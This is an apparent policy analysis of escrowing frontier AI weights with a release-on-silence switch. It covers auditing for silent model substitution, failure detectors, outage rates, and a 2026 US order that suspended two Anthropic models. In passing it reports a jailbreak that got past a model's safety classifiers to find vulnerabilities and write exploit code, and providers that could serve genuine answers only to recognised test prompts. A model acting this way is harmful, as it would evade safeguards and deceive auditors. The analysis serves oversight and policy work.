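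The tester therefore has to do most of the checking. It should send its queries through the recipient's own accounts and networks, because a tester can lose access when nobody else does. The White House order of September 2026 was aimed at British safety officials. If Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing from its own accounts, its queries would have failed even while British companies had normal service.

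The supplier's terms can also hinder testing. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because it did not want to hand over its private questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. An agreement could exempt the tester from such terms, but the supplier would then know which queries were tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could send recognised test prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The tester does better to accept the ordinary terms and write new, ordinary-looking questions each time.

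### Testing for silent degradation

A supplier could leave every account open but serve a worse model. Some unofficial resellers appear to do this already. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked 24 *endpoints*, addresses that are supposed to serve a named model, and 11 failed the fingerprint test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. This is only an analogy, because the resellers wanted to save money and a frontier supplier bound by an agreement between governments would have other motives.

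The simplest tests are weak. Cai and colleagues examined *quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. They trained classifiers to distinguish the original models' text from the quantised versions' text, but accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, about the same as guessing. Scores on standard exams also barely changed. A loss too small for any exam to detect arguably hardly needs a remedy. Newer methods are designed to detect a more worrying case, in which a supplier sends a tenth of requests to a much weaker model.

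Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, measure how surprising each answer would be if the promised model had written it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *surprisal* s of the token that actually appears is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the model's own probabilities also give the expected surprisal H and its variance σ². Adding these up over a whole answer gives a standardised score:

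z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Answers from the promised model should have a score, z, near zero. Another model's answers tend to contain words that the promised model would rarely choose there, which raises z. Honest operators also shift the scores, for instance by choosing a different *temperature*, the setting for how randomly a model picks its words. A different temperature shifts the scores of all the answers together, whereas partial substitution affects only some of them. Mei and colleagues therefore first find the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, and then count the answers that still score above 3. They set the alarm threshold by running the same procedure on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the model. In one of their four set-ups, the alarm goes off if more than 7 of 200 answers score above 3.

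In tests on two open models, none of 26 honest endpoints set off a false alarm in more than 6.9% of audits. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, 200 requests were enough to catch it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees.

The test's failures matter more for an escrow. One substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. On long answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the replies and the auditor sent 400 requests. A supplier under orders to withhold its newest model might well serve the previous one instead. The test can also raise false alarms. An endpoint that openly adds its own standing instructions to every conversation failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. An honest supplier that rewrote its standing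 instructions could fail in the same way.

The method also needs the promised model's weights to calculate the scores. For a closed model, only the supplier or an auditor with another copy could use the method, because the file in escrow is encrypted. Each extra copy increases the risk that the weights will be stolen.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, avoid this problem by asking models for random digits and coin tosses. Models are bad at randomness, each in its own way. The auditor collects answers from a trusted endpoint and from possible substitutes, and trains a classifier to recognise *tells*, answers that the promised model would rarely give. Suppose that a share ε of requests goes to the substitute and that a fraction q of its answers are tells. To see at least one tell with probability 1 − δ, the auditor needs this many queries:

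m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

If the substitute model handles a tenth of the requests and half of its answers contain signs that give it away, 60 queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. This works only if the promised model almost never produces the same signs. When the two models are very similar, the number of queries needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the share of requests the substitute handles, so halving that share quadruples the number of queries.

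In trials with 17 models, Zhang, Zhang and Qin had a substitute model answer 30% of requests. With 80 queries, they detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of audits. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which they set aside as too hard to tell apart. Many of those pairs were closely related models.

For a weights escrow, the trusted endpoint could be an ordinary account in the supplier's home country. The audit would then compare the recipient's service with the service at home, which suits the definition above. But it would also detect innocent differences. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies serving the same open model, they could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, because of quantisation and differences in low-level software. They leave out changes in how much reasoning a model does before it answers, since a reseller that bills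 by the token gains nothing from them, but a supplier under political pressure could make such changes without gaining anything. They also cite research in which a weaker model was trained to imitate the fingerprint of a better one.

An audit covers only the period in which it runs, so a switch would need one every day for years. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) proposes monitoring with *e-values*, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. If the monitor multiplies the daily e-values together, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 without a real change is at most one in a thousand, however long the monitoring lasts. This limits false alarms caused by random variation in the samples, but it cannot distinguish a routine update from a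 hostile one, and a supplier could easily recognise the proposal's fixed set of prompts.

Degradation can also be narrower than any of these tests assume. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, its system card disclosed that the model would give weaker help with building frontier AI systems. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage, which warned that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or make small changes to its weights, rather than switch to another model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that after researchers protested, the company apologised and made the restriction visible.

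Anthropic expected the hidden version to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If 200 test requests resembled general traffic, there would be a 6% chance that any of them was affected. To detect the hidden version reliably, a tester would have to ask about the subjects that the recipient's specialists work on.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in *trusted execution environments*, sealed areas of a chip that can certify which software and weights they are running. In their trial with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced output by less than 3%. The certificate would have to cover the classifiers and the routing as well as the weights, or it would be identical for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The recipient would also have to trust the chip's maker, which in the trial was Nvidia, another American company.

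### Was the returned Fable 5 full access?

Fable 5 returned on 1 July under the same name but with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique that prompted the government's order. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic said it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The weaker Opus 4.8 answered those requests instead, and the user received a notice.

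The loss was very uneven. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores before and after the suspension. On a set of software engineering tasks, its score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, which was still the best of any model. Nearly all of the drop came from diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. On professional services tasks, its score was almost unchanged, at 43.3% against 43.6%. A ministry that used Fable 5 to draft documents would hardly have noticed the change, but a team that used it to keep a power grid's software running might have felt that they had lost the model.

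Subscribers also got less access to Fable 5. At first, they could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic later extended subscribers' full access until 12 July.

Whether a model passes a test can depend on how the tester scores fallback answers. Before the suspension, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure. The first figure describes the service as a whole, and the second is closer to what the promised model contributed. An agreement that specified a score but not how to count refusals would invite a dispute.

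Testers can at least count fallbacks that are visible. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a guide to the institute's testing software, the software records which model produced each answer. If the supplier labelled answers honestly, a tester could report the share that came from the promised model for each subject. That share would change over time as the supplier updated its safeguards. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut fallbacks on biology questions by about 85%, though questions on virology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

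Under the definition proposed above, the returned Fable 5 probably counts as continued access. The service was reduced, but American subscribers met the same classifier, and Anthropic described no separate, weaker version for foreigners. Mythos 5 in late June fails the same test, because some American organisations had it back while foreign partners were waiting. A supplier could also weaken the public model for everyone and give selected domestic organisations a better one, which a comparison with ordinary American subscribers would miss. The test should therefore compare a foreign ministry's service with an American government department's, and a foreign bank's with an American bank's.

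Another reason not to let a drop in quality stop the heartbeat is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, and a release would not include the classifiers, which are separate systems. A recipient that successfully complained about Fable 5's new restrictions would therefore receive something close to Mythos 5, a model it had never been promised and one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Lower fees or a longer contract would be a more proportionate remedy.

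## How often would an ordinary outage set it off?

Outages of AI services usually last hours, so a timeout of a few days would outlast nearly all of them. The remaining risk comes from rare events that stop the service, or only the heartbeat, for weeks. There is too little data to estimate how often these happen. Researchers in distributed computing, the study of machines that cooperate over a network, have dealt with a smaller version of this problem since the 1980s.

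### Crashed or only slow?

If messages can take any length of time to arrive, a computer waiting for a message from another can never conclude that the other has crashed, because the message may still be on its way. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) assumes such delays. It proves that if even one computer in a group might crash, no method can guarantee that the group will ever agree on a single yes or no, even if every message eventually arrives.

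Their computers have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts. The key holders of an escrow do have clocks, and they treat four weeks of silence as a cutoff. This rule always produces a decision, but it can mistake an outage for a cutoff.

Even a perfect test for crashes would not solve the escrow's problem, because it would not show whether anyone had ordered the machine to stop.

Engineers deal with this uncertainty by designing systems that tolerate mistakes. A *failure detector* is a program that lists the machines it currently suspects of having crashed, usually because their heartbeats are late. If a late heartbeat arrives, the program takes that machine off the list and can allow it more time in future. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg showed that computers can reach agreement using a detector that keeps making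 mistakes, as long as most of the computers keep working. If the detector malfunctions completely, the computers may never reach a decision, but they will not make conflicting ones.

Lengthening the timeout after a false alarm works when the false alarm itself does no permanent harm. A release-on-silence switch releases the weights at the first false alarm, so a longer timeout afterwards would come too late.

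Chandra and Toueg also mention Isis, a toolkit for building fault-tolerant software, which handled mistakes differently. If other machines wrongly suspected that a healthy one had failed, Isis forced it to shut down, which made the suspicion true. Similarly, if a faulty timer released a supplier's weights, the supplier might then actually withdraw the service.

Reis and Vieira (2017), in *Quality of Service of an Asynchronous Crash-Recovery Leader Election Algorithm*, point out that most work on the reliability of failure detectors assumes that a crashed machine never comes back. AI services nearly always come back. Reis and Vieira instead use a model in which a machine still counts as correct if it crashes and recovers a limited number of times. By that standard, a supplier that returned after two months would have counted as correct throughout the outage, even though a four-week timeout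 would already have expired.

### Measuring a detector's mistakes

Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, proposed three measures that researchers still use:

- **Detection time** is how long the detector takes, after a real crash, to start suspecting the machine for good.
- **Mistake recurrence time** is the time from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
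- **Mistake duration** is how long a false suspicion lasts before the detector corrects it.

In an escrow, the detection time is roughly the timeout. The mistake duration hardly matters, because correcting a mistake does not bring the weights back. The important figure is how long the switch can run before its first mistake, which an overall accuracy score may not show. Chen and colleagues compare two detectors that are each right 75% of the time. One makes a mistake every 16 units of time and takes 4 units to correct it, while the other makes a mistake every 4 units and takes 1 to correct it. An escrow using the second detector would wrongly release its weights in about a quarter of the time.

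Chen and colleagues also calculate the settings from the requirements. In their example, the detector must notice a crash within 30 seconds, make no more than one mistake a month on average, and correct its mistakes within a minute on average. If the network loses 1% of messages and the average delay is 0.02 seconds, one heartbeat every 9.97 seconds is enough. With these settings, the detector falsely suspects a crash only if three heartbeats in a row are lost or late.

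All of these detectors give a verdict of either "trust" or "suspect". Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced the verdict with a level of suspicion that rises as the silence continues:

φ = −log₁₀(probability that a heartbeat would arrive even later than this)

The chance that a late heartbeat will prove the suspicion wrong is supposed to be about 10% if an operator acts when φ reaches 1, 1% at 2, and 0.1% at 3. The operator can therefore respond in stages. In one example, a computer that distributes work stops sending new jobs to a silent machine when φ is low, reassigns its unfinished jobs when φ is moderate, and removes the machine from its list only when φ is high. The key holders of an escrow could likewise telephone the supplier after a few days, meet after two weeks, and release their shares only after a much longer silence.

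The value of φ should not be taken literally. The method estimates the chance of a mistake from recent heartbeats, assuming that the intervals between them follow a bell curve. If weekly heartbeats vary with a standard deviation of six hours, one that is two days late is eight standard deviations late, and φ rises above 15. That would put the chance of a mistake below one in a thousand trillion, although a flooded server room could easily explain the delay.

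The scale was unreliable in Hayashibara and colleagues' own trial too. Single lost messages kept causing false suspicions until the threshold was somewhere between 8 and 12, even though a threshold of 8 should mean a one-in-100-million chance of a mistake.

### A benchmark in milliseconds

*Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?* (Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini, November 2026) compares 13 failure detectors. Four machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium exchanged heartbeats 10 or 100 times a second, and each recording lasted 24 hours. Ten detectors worked from the same recordings, and the other three had to run live because they send their own messages.

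Wang and colleagues set limits on detection time, from 50 to 2,000 milliseconds, and looked for the detector that made the fewest mistakes or spent the least time in error. No detector was best in every case. With a limit of 500 milliseconds, the 2W detector, which predicts the next heartbeat from both a long history and the most recent arrival, did best in 12 of 16 comparisons. Under stricter limits, the best detector depended on the conditions and the measure of error.

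We can learn little from these rankings about an escrow, whose timer would run about a million times more slowly. A day's recording at the faster rate contains about 8.6 million heartbeats. A supplier that sent one a week would take more than 160,000 years to send that many, so nobody will ever tune an escrow's timer on a comparable amount of data.

The effect of sending heartbeats more often probably applies to escrows. With a detection limit of 100 milliseconds, raising the heartbeat rate from 10 to 100 a second cut the rate of mistakes by 99%. With a limit of 500 milliseconds, the slower heartbeat rate did slightly better. An escrow with a timeout of several weeks would similarly gain little accuracy from sending heartbeats hourly instead of daily.

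In one of the benchmark's recordings, a machine's heartbeats stopped for 219.7 seconds, about 22,000 times the normal interval. This counted as a single mistake, but it raised the best detector's share of time in error to about 0.1%, compared with 0.03% in the other recordings. Predicting the next heartbeat more accurately could not have helped, because the longest fixed safety margin in the trial was 12 seconds. A month-long outage would pose the same problem for an escrow timer.

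### Why the reassuring calculation misleads

The inputs in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose that the supplier sends one heartbeat a week, that each has a 1% chance of going missing, and that the switch acts after four misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that four particular heartbeats all go missing is

0.01⁴ = 0.00000001

Chen and colleagues show that the average time between false suspicions is the heartbeat interval divided by the chance that a new one begins at any given check. Here that is about 100 million weeks, or nearly two million years. Over a ten-year agreement, the chance of a false trigger would be about 1 in 190,000.

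The calculation fails if one cause can stop all four heartbeats. Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes independence, which they say holds in practice only when the heartbeats are far enough apart. A week is long enough for a congested network to clear, but a war or a burnt-out building can affect a month of heartbeats.

Suppose instead that outages longer than the timeout begin 0.02 times a year on average, or once in 50 years, and strike at random. The chance of at least one in ten years is

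1 − e^(−0.02 × 10) ≈ 0.18

At 18%, the risk is about 35,000 times higher than in the first calculation. Each extra week in the timeout makes a false trigger 100 times rarer in the model where misses are independent, but in the model where they share a cause, an extra week helps only if the outage ends during that week.

In practice, heartbeats go missing in clusters. Hayashibara and colleagues sent nearly six million heartbeats from Switzerland to Japan in one week, about ten a second, and only 0.4% failed to arrive. If the losses had been independent, the chance of losing even four in a row at any point that week would have been about 1 in 700. In fact, there were 48 runs of more than 25 consecutive losses. The longest was 1,093 heartbeats, or nearly two minutes of silence, and the five longest made up 15% of all the losses.

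Even modest clustering of misses invalidates the first estimate. If the overall miss rate stays at 1% but half of all misses are followed by another the next week, a new run of misses begins in 0.5% of weeks, and one run in eight reaches four weeks. The switch would then release the weights about once in 1,600 weeks, or 31 years.

### How long AI outages last

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. It contains 3,085 separate incidents for 17 developers of *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models behind services such as ChatGPT. Wu classes 709 of them as disruptions relevant to software developers that lasted between one and 24 hours. These total 2,586.5 hours, an average of about 3.6 hours each, and each company had roughly two a month.

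If none of a company's disruptions overlapped, its average service was disrupted for about 1% of the period. The 1% chance in the calculation above is therefore plausible for a supplier that sends each heartbeat only once. If the supplier kept retrying, the key holders would still receive the heartbeat after a four-hour outage, about four hours late.

Many requests also get through during an outage. On 9 June 2025, according to OpenAI, a routine operating system update restarted a network program on its servers, which deleted the routes connecting many of them to the network. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and about 25% of API requests failed. Engineers had no emergency tool for restoring the connections quickly, and full service took more than 15 hours to return.

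A heartbeat program on a healthy server would probably have succeeded within a few attempts. On one of the disconnected servers, it would have kept failing until someone repaired the machine. Several back-up programs could have failed together if their servers had all received the same update. OpenAI has since turned off automatic daily updates on these machines. A week later, OpenAI's *Increased Errors in ChatGPT* (2025) recorded a much smaller incident, which ended 16 minutes after the first notice.

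Faults in shared equipment are common in the AI industry. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examines incidents at Microsoft and finds that infrastructure is the main source of problems for services that run language models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. A supplier could cause any of these failures in all its data centres at once by making the same change in each.

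Large cloud and network companies also had serious outages in late 2025, but each ended within a day. Amazon's lasted about 15 hours on 20 October, Microsoft's about eight hours on 29 October, and Cloudflare's about six hours on 18 November.

Wu's count of 709 excludes disruptions of more than 24 hours, so it can't be used to estimate how often an AI service fails for weeks. Even a record with no four-week outages would be weak evidence that they are rare, because 17 companies over 21 months amount to only about 30 years of combined service. If such outages happened once in ten years per company, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. At that rate, the risk of a false trigger over a ten-year agreement would be 63%. To rule out a rate above 0.02 a year per company with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 150 years of combined service without a four-week outage.

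### Losses that last for weeks

No frontier AI service is known to have had an accidental outage lasting a month, so the evidence on long outages comes from other systems. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon shut down hundreds of public systems, and most were still down two weeks later. One of them, a file store for civil servants, had no outside back-up, so its contents were permanently lost.

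A frontier supplier usually serves its models from many data centres, so a fire at one would be unlikely to end its service. But the fire could stop the heartbeats if the supplier kept its only signing machine there.

A whole country can also lose its connection. After a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's undersea cable in January 2022, the main island waited about five weeks for a repair. Sudan's military rulers blocked most internet access for about five weeks in 2019. In Ethiopia's Tigray region, war and a government blackout cut most people off for much of the two years after November 2020.

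These events matter because a good heartbeat depends on tests run through the recipient's own networks, though none of them would have stopped an American supplier from sending messages to seven key holders elsewhere. If Tonga had been the recipient, those tests would have failed for five weeks while the supplier's service worked normally everywhere else. A four-week timeout would have run out before the repair ship finished. A recipient could also cut its own connection on purpose, and this form of sabotage needs separate protection.

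Insolvency is different because the service may never return. In September 2013, the cloud storage company Nirvanix told customers they had about two weeks to remove their data before it closed. However long the timeout, a permanent closure would eventually trigger the switch. The release would strictly be a false trigger, since the supplier did not choose to withdraw access, but the recipient would have lost the model as completely as in a deliberate cutoff. The agreement should therefore state whether insolvency is a ground for release, rather than leave the outcome to the timer.

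### Expired certificates and lost keys

Small mistakes in the heartbeat system itself may be more likely than disasters. Computers often rely on a *certificate*, a signed file that links a public key to its owner and has an expiry date. In December 2018, certificates expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to mobile operators in several countries. O2 customers in Britain lost mobile data for about a day, and SoftBank customers in Japan lost service for several hours.

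The two networks were on different continents and had different owners, but they used the same supplier's software. Seven key holders in seven countries would be just as exposed if they all checked heartbeats with the same program. Spreading the key holders across legal systems protects against a court order, but to protect against an expired certificate, they would need different software or at least certificates with different expiry dates.

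The mobile operators learned of the fault at once because millions of people lost service. But if a heartbeat stopped while the model was still working, no customer would complain, and the fault might go unnoticed until the timeout was nearly over. A long timeout helps only if someone uses the time to make repairs, so each key holder should contact the supplier after the first missed heartbeat, by telephone or some other route that does not depend on the same servers as the heartbeat.

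A lost signing key is harder to fix, because the key holders would reject everything the supplier sent without it. Even experts lose keys. In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to repeat an election because one of its three trustees had lost a key needed to count the votes. A supplier could keep a spare signing key in another city. The agreement could also let the supplier register a new key after the key holders had checked its identity in person. This might take a few days if the procedure were already in place, but otherwise lawyers would have to negotiate it while the timer was running.

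### Which timeouts remove which causes

A timeout protects against outages somewhat shorter than its full length, because the timer starts at the last valid heartbeat rather than when the outage begins. If heartbeats are weekly and an outage starts just before one is due, a four-week timeout would run out after about three weeks of outage. With daily heartbeats, it would run out after about 27 days. The table assumes daily heartbeats and a supplier that keeps trying to send them.

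| Timeout | Causes that should end in time | Causes that could still set off the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | The 709 disruptions in Wu's count and the big cloud outages of late 2025 | A heartbeat fault that nobody notices over a long weekend |
| 2 weeks | Expired certificates, and lost keys if a replacement procedure exists | A fire like Daejeon's at a supplier without a second site |
| 2 months | Breaks in connection like those in Tonga and Sudan | A long war, or a lost key with no replacement procedure |
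| Any length | – | Insolvency, or a heartbeat fault that nobody ever repairs |

A two-day timeout rules out by far the largest number of outages. Extending the timeout from two weeks to two months rules out only a few more rare events and makes the recipient wait six weeks longer after a real cutoff, so the best timeout depends on how much harm each kind of error would do as well as on how long outages last. Most accidents that outlast two months would continue for years or never end, so a longer timer would do little to stop them from triggering a release.

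## Could a government order or a sanctions dispute set it off?

A government order can keep a service off for longer than almost any outage. In June 2026, a US government order made two Anthropic models unavailable to ordinary customers for 19 days. A switch with a two-week timeout would have released the models' weights.

### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. An official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed. Christakis mentions reports of a ninety-minute ultimatum.

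Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, even one who was inside the United States or worked for Anthropic. The requirement applied "until further notice", and News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company called the order a misunderstanding but complied that night.

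The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Even checking each user at login might not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that companies build models into internal tools and automated workflows, which a foreign employee can use without logging in to the model.

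Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. The letter dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained subject to controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

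### Five timers

Suppose a foreign government had a release-on-silence switch for Fable 5, the supplier sent a heartbeat every day, and the last valid one arrived on 12 June.

| Timeout | Runs out on | Situation that day | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 15 June | Both models off for everyone | Yes |
| 7 days | 19 June | Both models off for everyone | Yes |
| 14 days | 26 June | Mythos 5 returning to approved US organisations, Fable 5 still off | Yes, four days before the controls were lifted |
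| 21 days | 3 July | Fable 5 back for two days | No |
| 30 days | 12 July | Fable 5 back for eleven days | No |

A 21-day timer would have avoided releasing the weights only narrowly, if at all, depending on which day of the week the supplier sent its weekly heartbeat. If the last valid heartbeat had arrived on launch day, 9 June, the timer would have run out on 30 June, and the key holders would have sent out their shares the day before the service returned.

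Nobody could have known on 26 June that the suspension had only days left. On the first night, the official quoted by Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government's security systems were hardened, which might happen within a few weeks. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide. A day later, Afek Shamir predicted in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) that access would probably return, because the order also kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from their work. The prediction was right, but it was weak grounds for a decision that the key holders could never reverse.

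Every foreign customer lost service on the same evening, so each of the three shorter timers would have released the weights to every country that held such a switch. If ten countries had held 14-day switches, all ten would have received the weights on 26 June. An order naming only one country could also set off the switches of others that have no quarrel with Washington, because a supplier that could not identify the named country's nationals might again shut off everyone.

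The table also assumes that the weights were already in escrow, which is doubtful for a model three days old. An auditor is unlikely to have finished checking the deposit by 12 June. If the previous deposit could still be released until that check was done, as a careful agreement would require, the key holders might have released the weights of an older model such as Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover and the supplier had never stopped providing.

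The result is less clear for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced on 1 July that it had restored access to both models, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations. The 21-day and 30-day timers might therefore also have run out for a foreign partner.

Sources disagree about whether the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had gained access to Mythos by July. Several accounts say Europe gained access in early June and lost it days later, but MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) quotes the European Commission as saying on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to effective access. If the Commission is right, a switch armed by the first day of service would not have protected ENISA, because service had not begun. A timer that started with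 the offer would have counted the negotiations over the terms of access as time without service. Techzine also gives those negotiations as a cause of the delay.

### Kill switch or hasty safety measure?

Many European politicians saw the order as the coercion they had been warning about. Three days later, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) declared that the kill switch was "no longer a hypothesis". Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to Shamir. One government had removed a frontier model from the whole world overnight, which supports their view. The evidence that the order was meant as coercion is weaker, because coercion normally comes with a demand, and no demand on a European government has come to light.

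Another hostile reading is that the June order was aimed at Anthropic itself. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes the resulting speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out. If so, foreign customers were affected by a domestic dispute that wasn't about them.

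The argument that officials were responding hastily to a safety concern rests mainly on their first request. Christakis stresses that they reportedly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, including Americans. When the company refused, they turned to export controls, which apply to foreigners by design. Christakis adds that, according to the New York Times, some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, also write that the stated reason "proved overstated".

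This second account fits the first two weeks better. It fits less well after 26 June, when Washington restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, all of them American. Part of Christakis's argument is that Americans had lost the models just as Europeans had, which was no longer true of Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the policy volatile, which describes both periods without assuming that Washington had a plan.

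Volatility is a serious problem for a switch meant to deter. A penalty can influence only people who consider it, and officials who give a company ninety minutes are unlikely to check which foreign governments have a claim to its weights. The switch would not have prevented the suspension, but it would still have released the model.

### Releasing a model because its filters were in doubt

The government said it was worried that foreign military intelligence services might gain access to the models' abilities. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, names China and Russia among the countries of concern. The Amazon technique had got past Fable 5's safety classifiers. While Anthropic was training a better classifier, a 14-day switch would have given foreign governments the weights without any classifiers.

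Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the report. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration. On this evidence the flaw exposed very little, whereas releasing the weights would expose everything the classifiers were blocking.

The supplier could put its classifiers in the escrow too, and a responsible recipient might run them. Training also builds some caution into the weights. But the recipient or a thief could remove both safeguards.

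When service is suspended for safety reasons, a timer also tends to release the most dangerous models. If a suspected flaw turns out to be trivial, the supplier and the government can settle the matter in days, and service returns before the timeout. A serious flaw may take months to repair, so the timer is more likely to run out. Lengthening the timeout prevents releases over trivial flaws first, so the releases that remain are likely to involve serious ones.

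### Which law did the order use?

For the first few days outsiders could only guess, because the letter was secret. Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018** allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, says that the department can impose such a control simply by informing a person that a licence is required.
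- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect on receipt, without public consultation, and the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China. The members of Congress asked whether the department had skipped the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies a new technology for control.

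Both grounds were a poor fit for a hosted model. The rule on military intelligence concerns a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the order covered nationals of every country. Mayer Brown also points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, advising companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the same point about Fable 5, whose users sent prompts and received answers but never saw the weights.

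No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned.

### Why the release could be a crime

The legal doubts about the June order would not protect a release of weights, because the US government would have a stronger legal basis for blocking the release than it had for cutting off the service. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Giving someone access to weights probably does count as releasing technology, according to Harvard Law Review.

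No general rule on weights currently appears to prevent a release. The Biden administration wrote one in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it. But the June letter required a licence to export the models themselves, and a similar letter could forbid a release within hours.

Encrypting the weights could keep the deposit from counting as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sets out the exemption in *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*. Sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects the file and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. The recipient could then keep the encrypted weights from the first day. But the exemption applies only if no third party receives the means of decryption, and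 an escrow gives shares of the key to seven third parties. The regulation doesn't mention split keys, so a careful supplier would ask for a licence before making the deposit.

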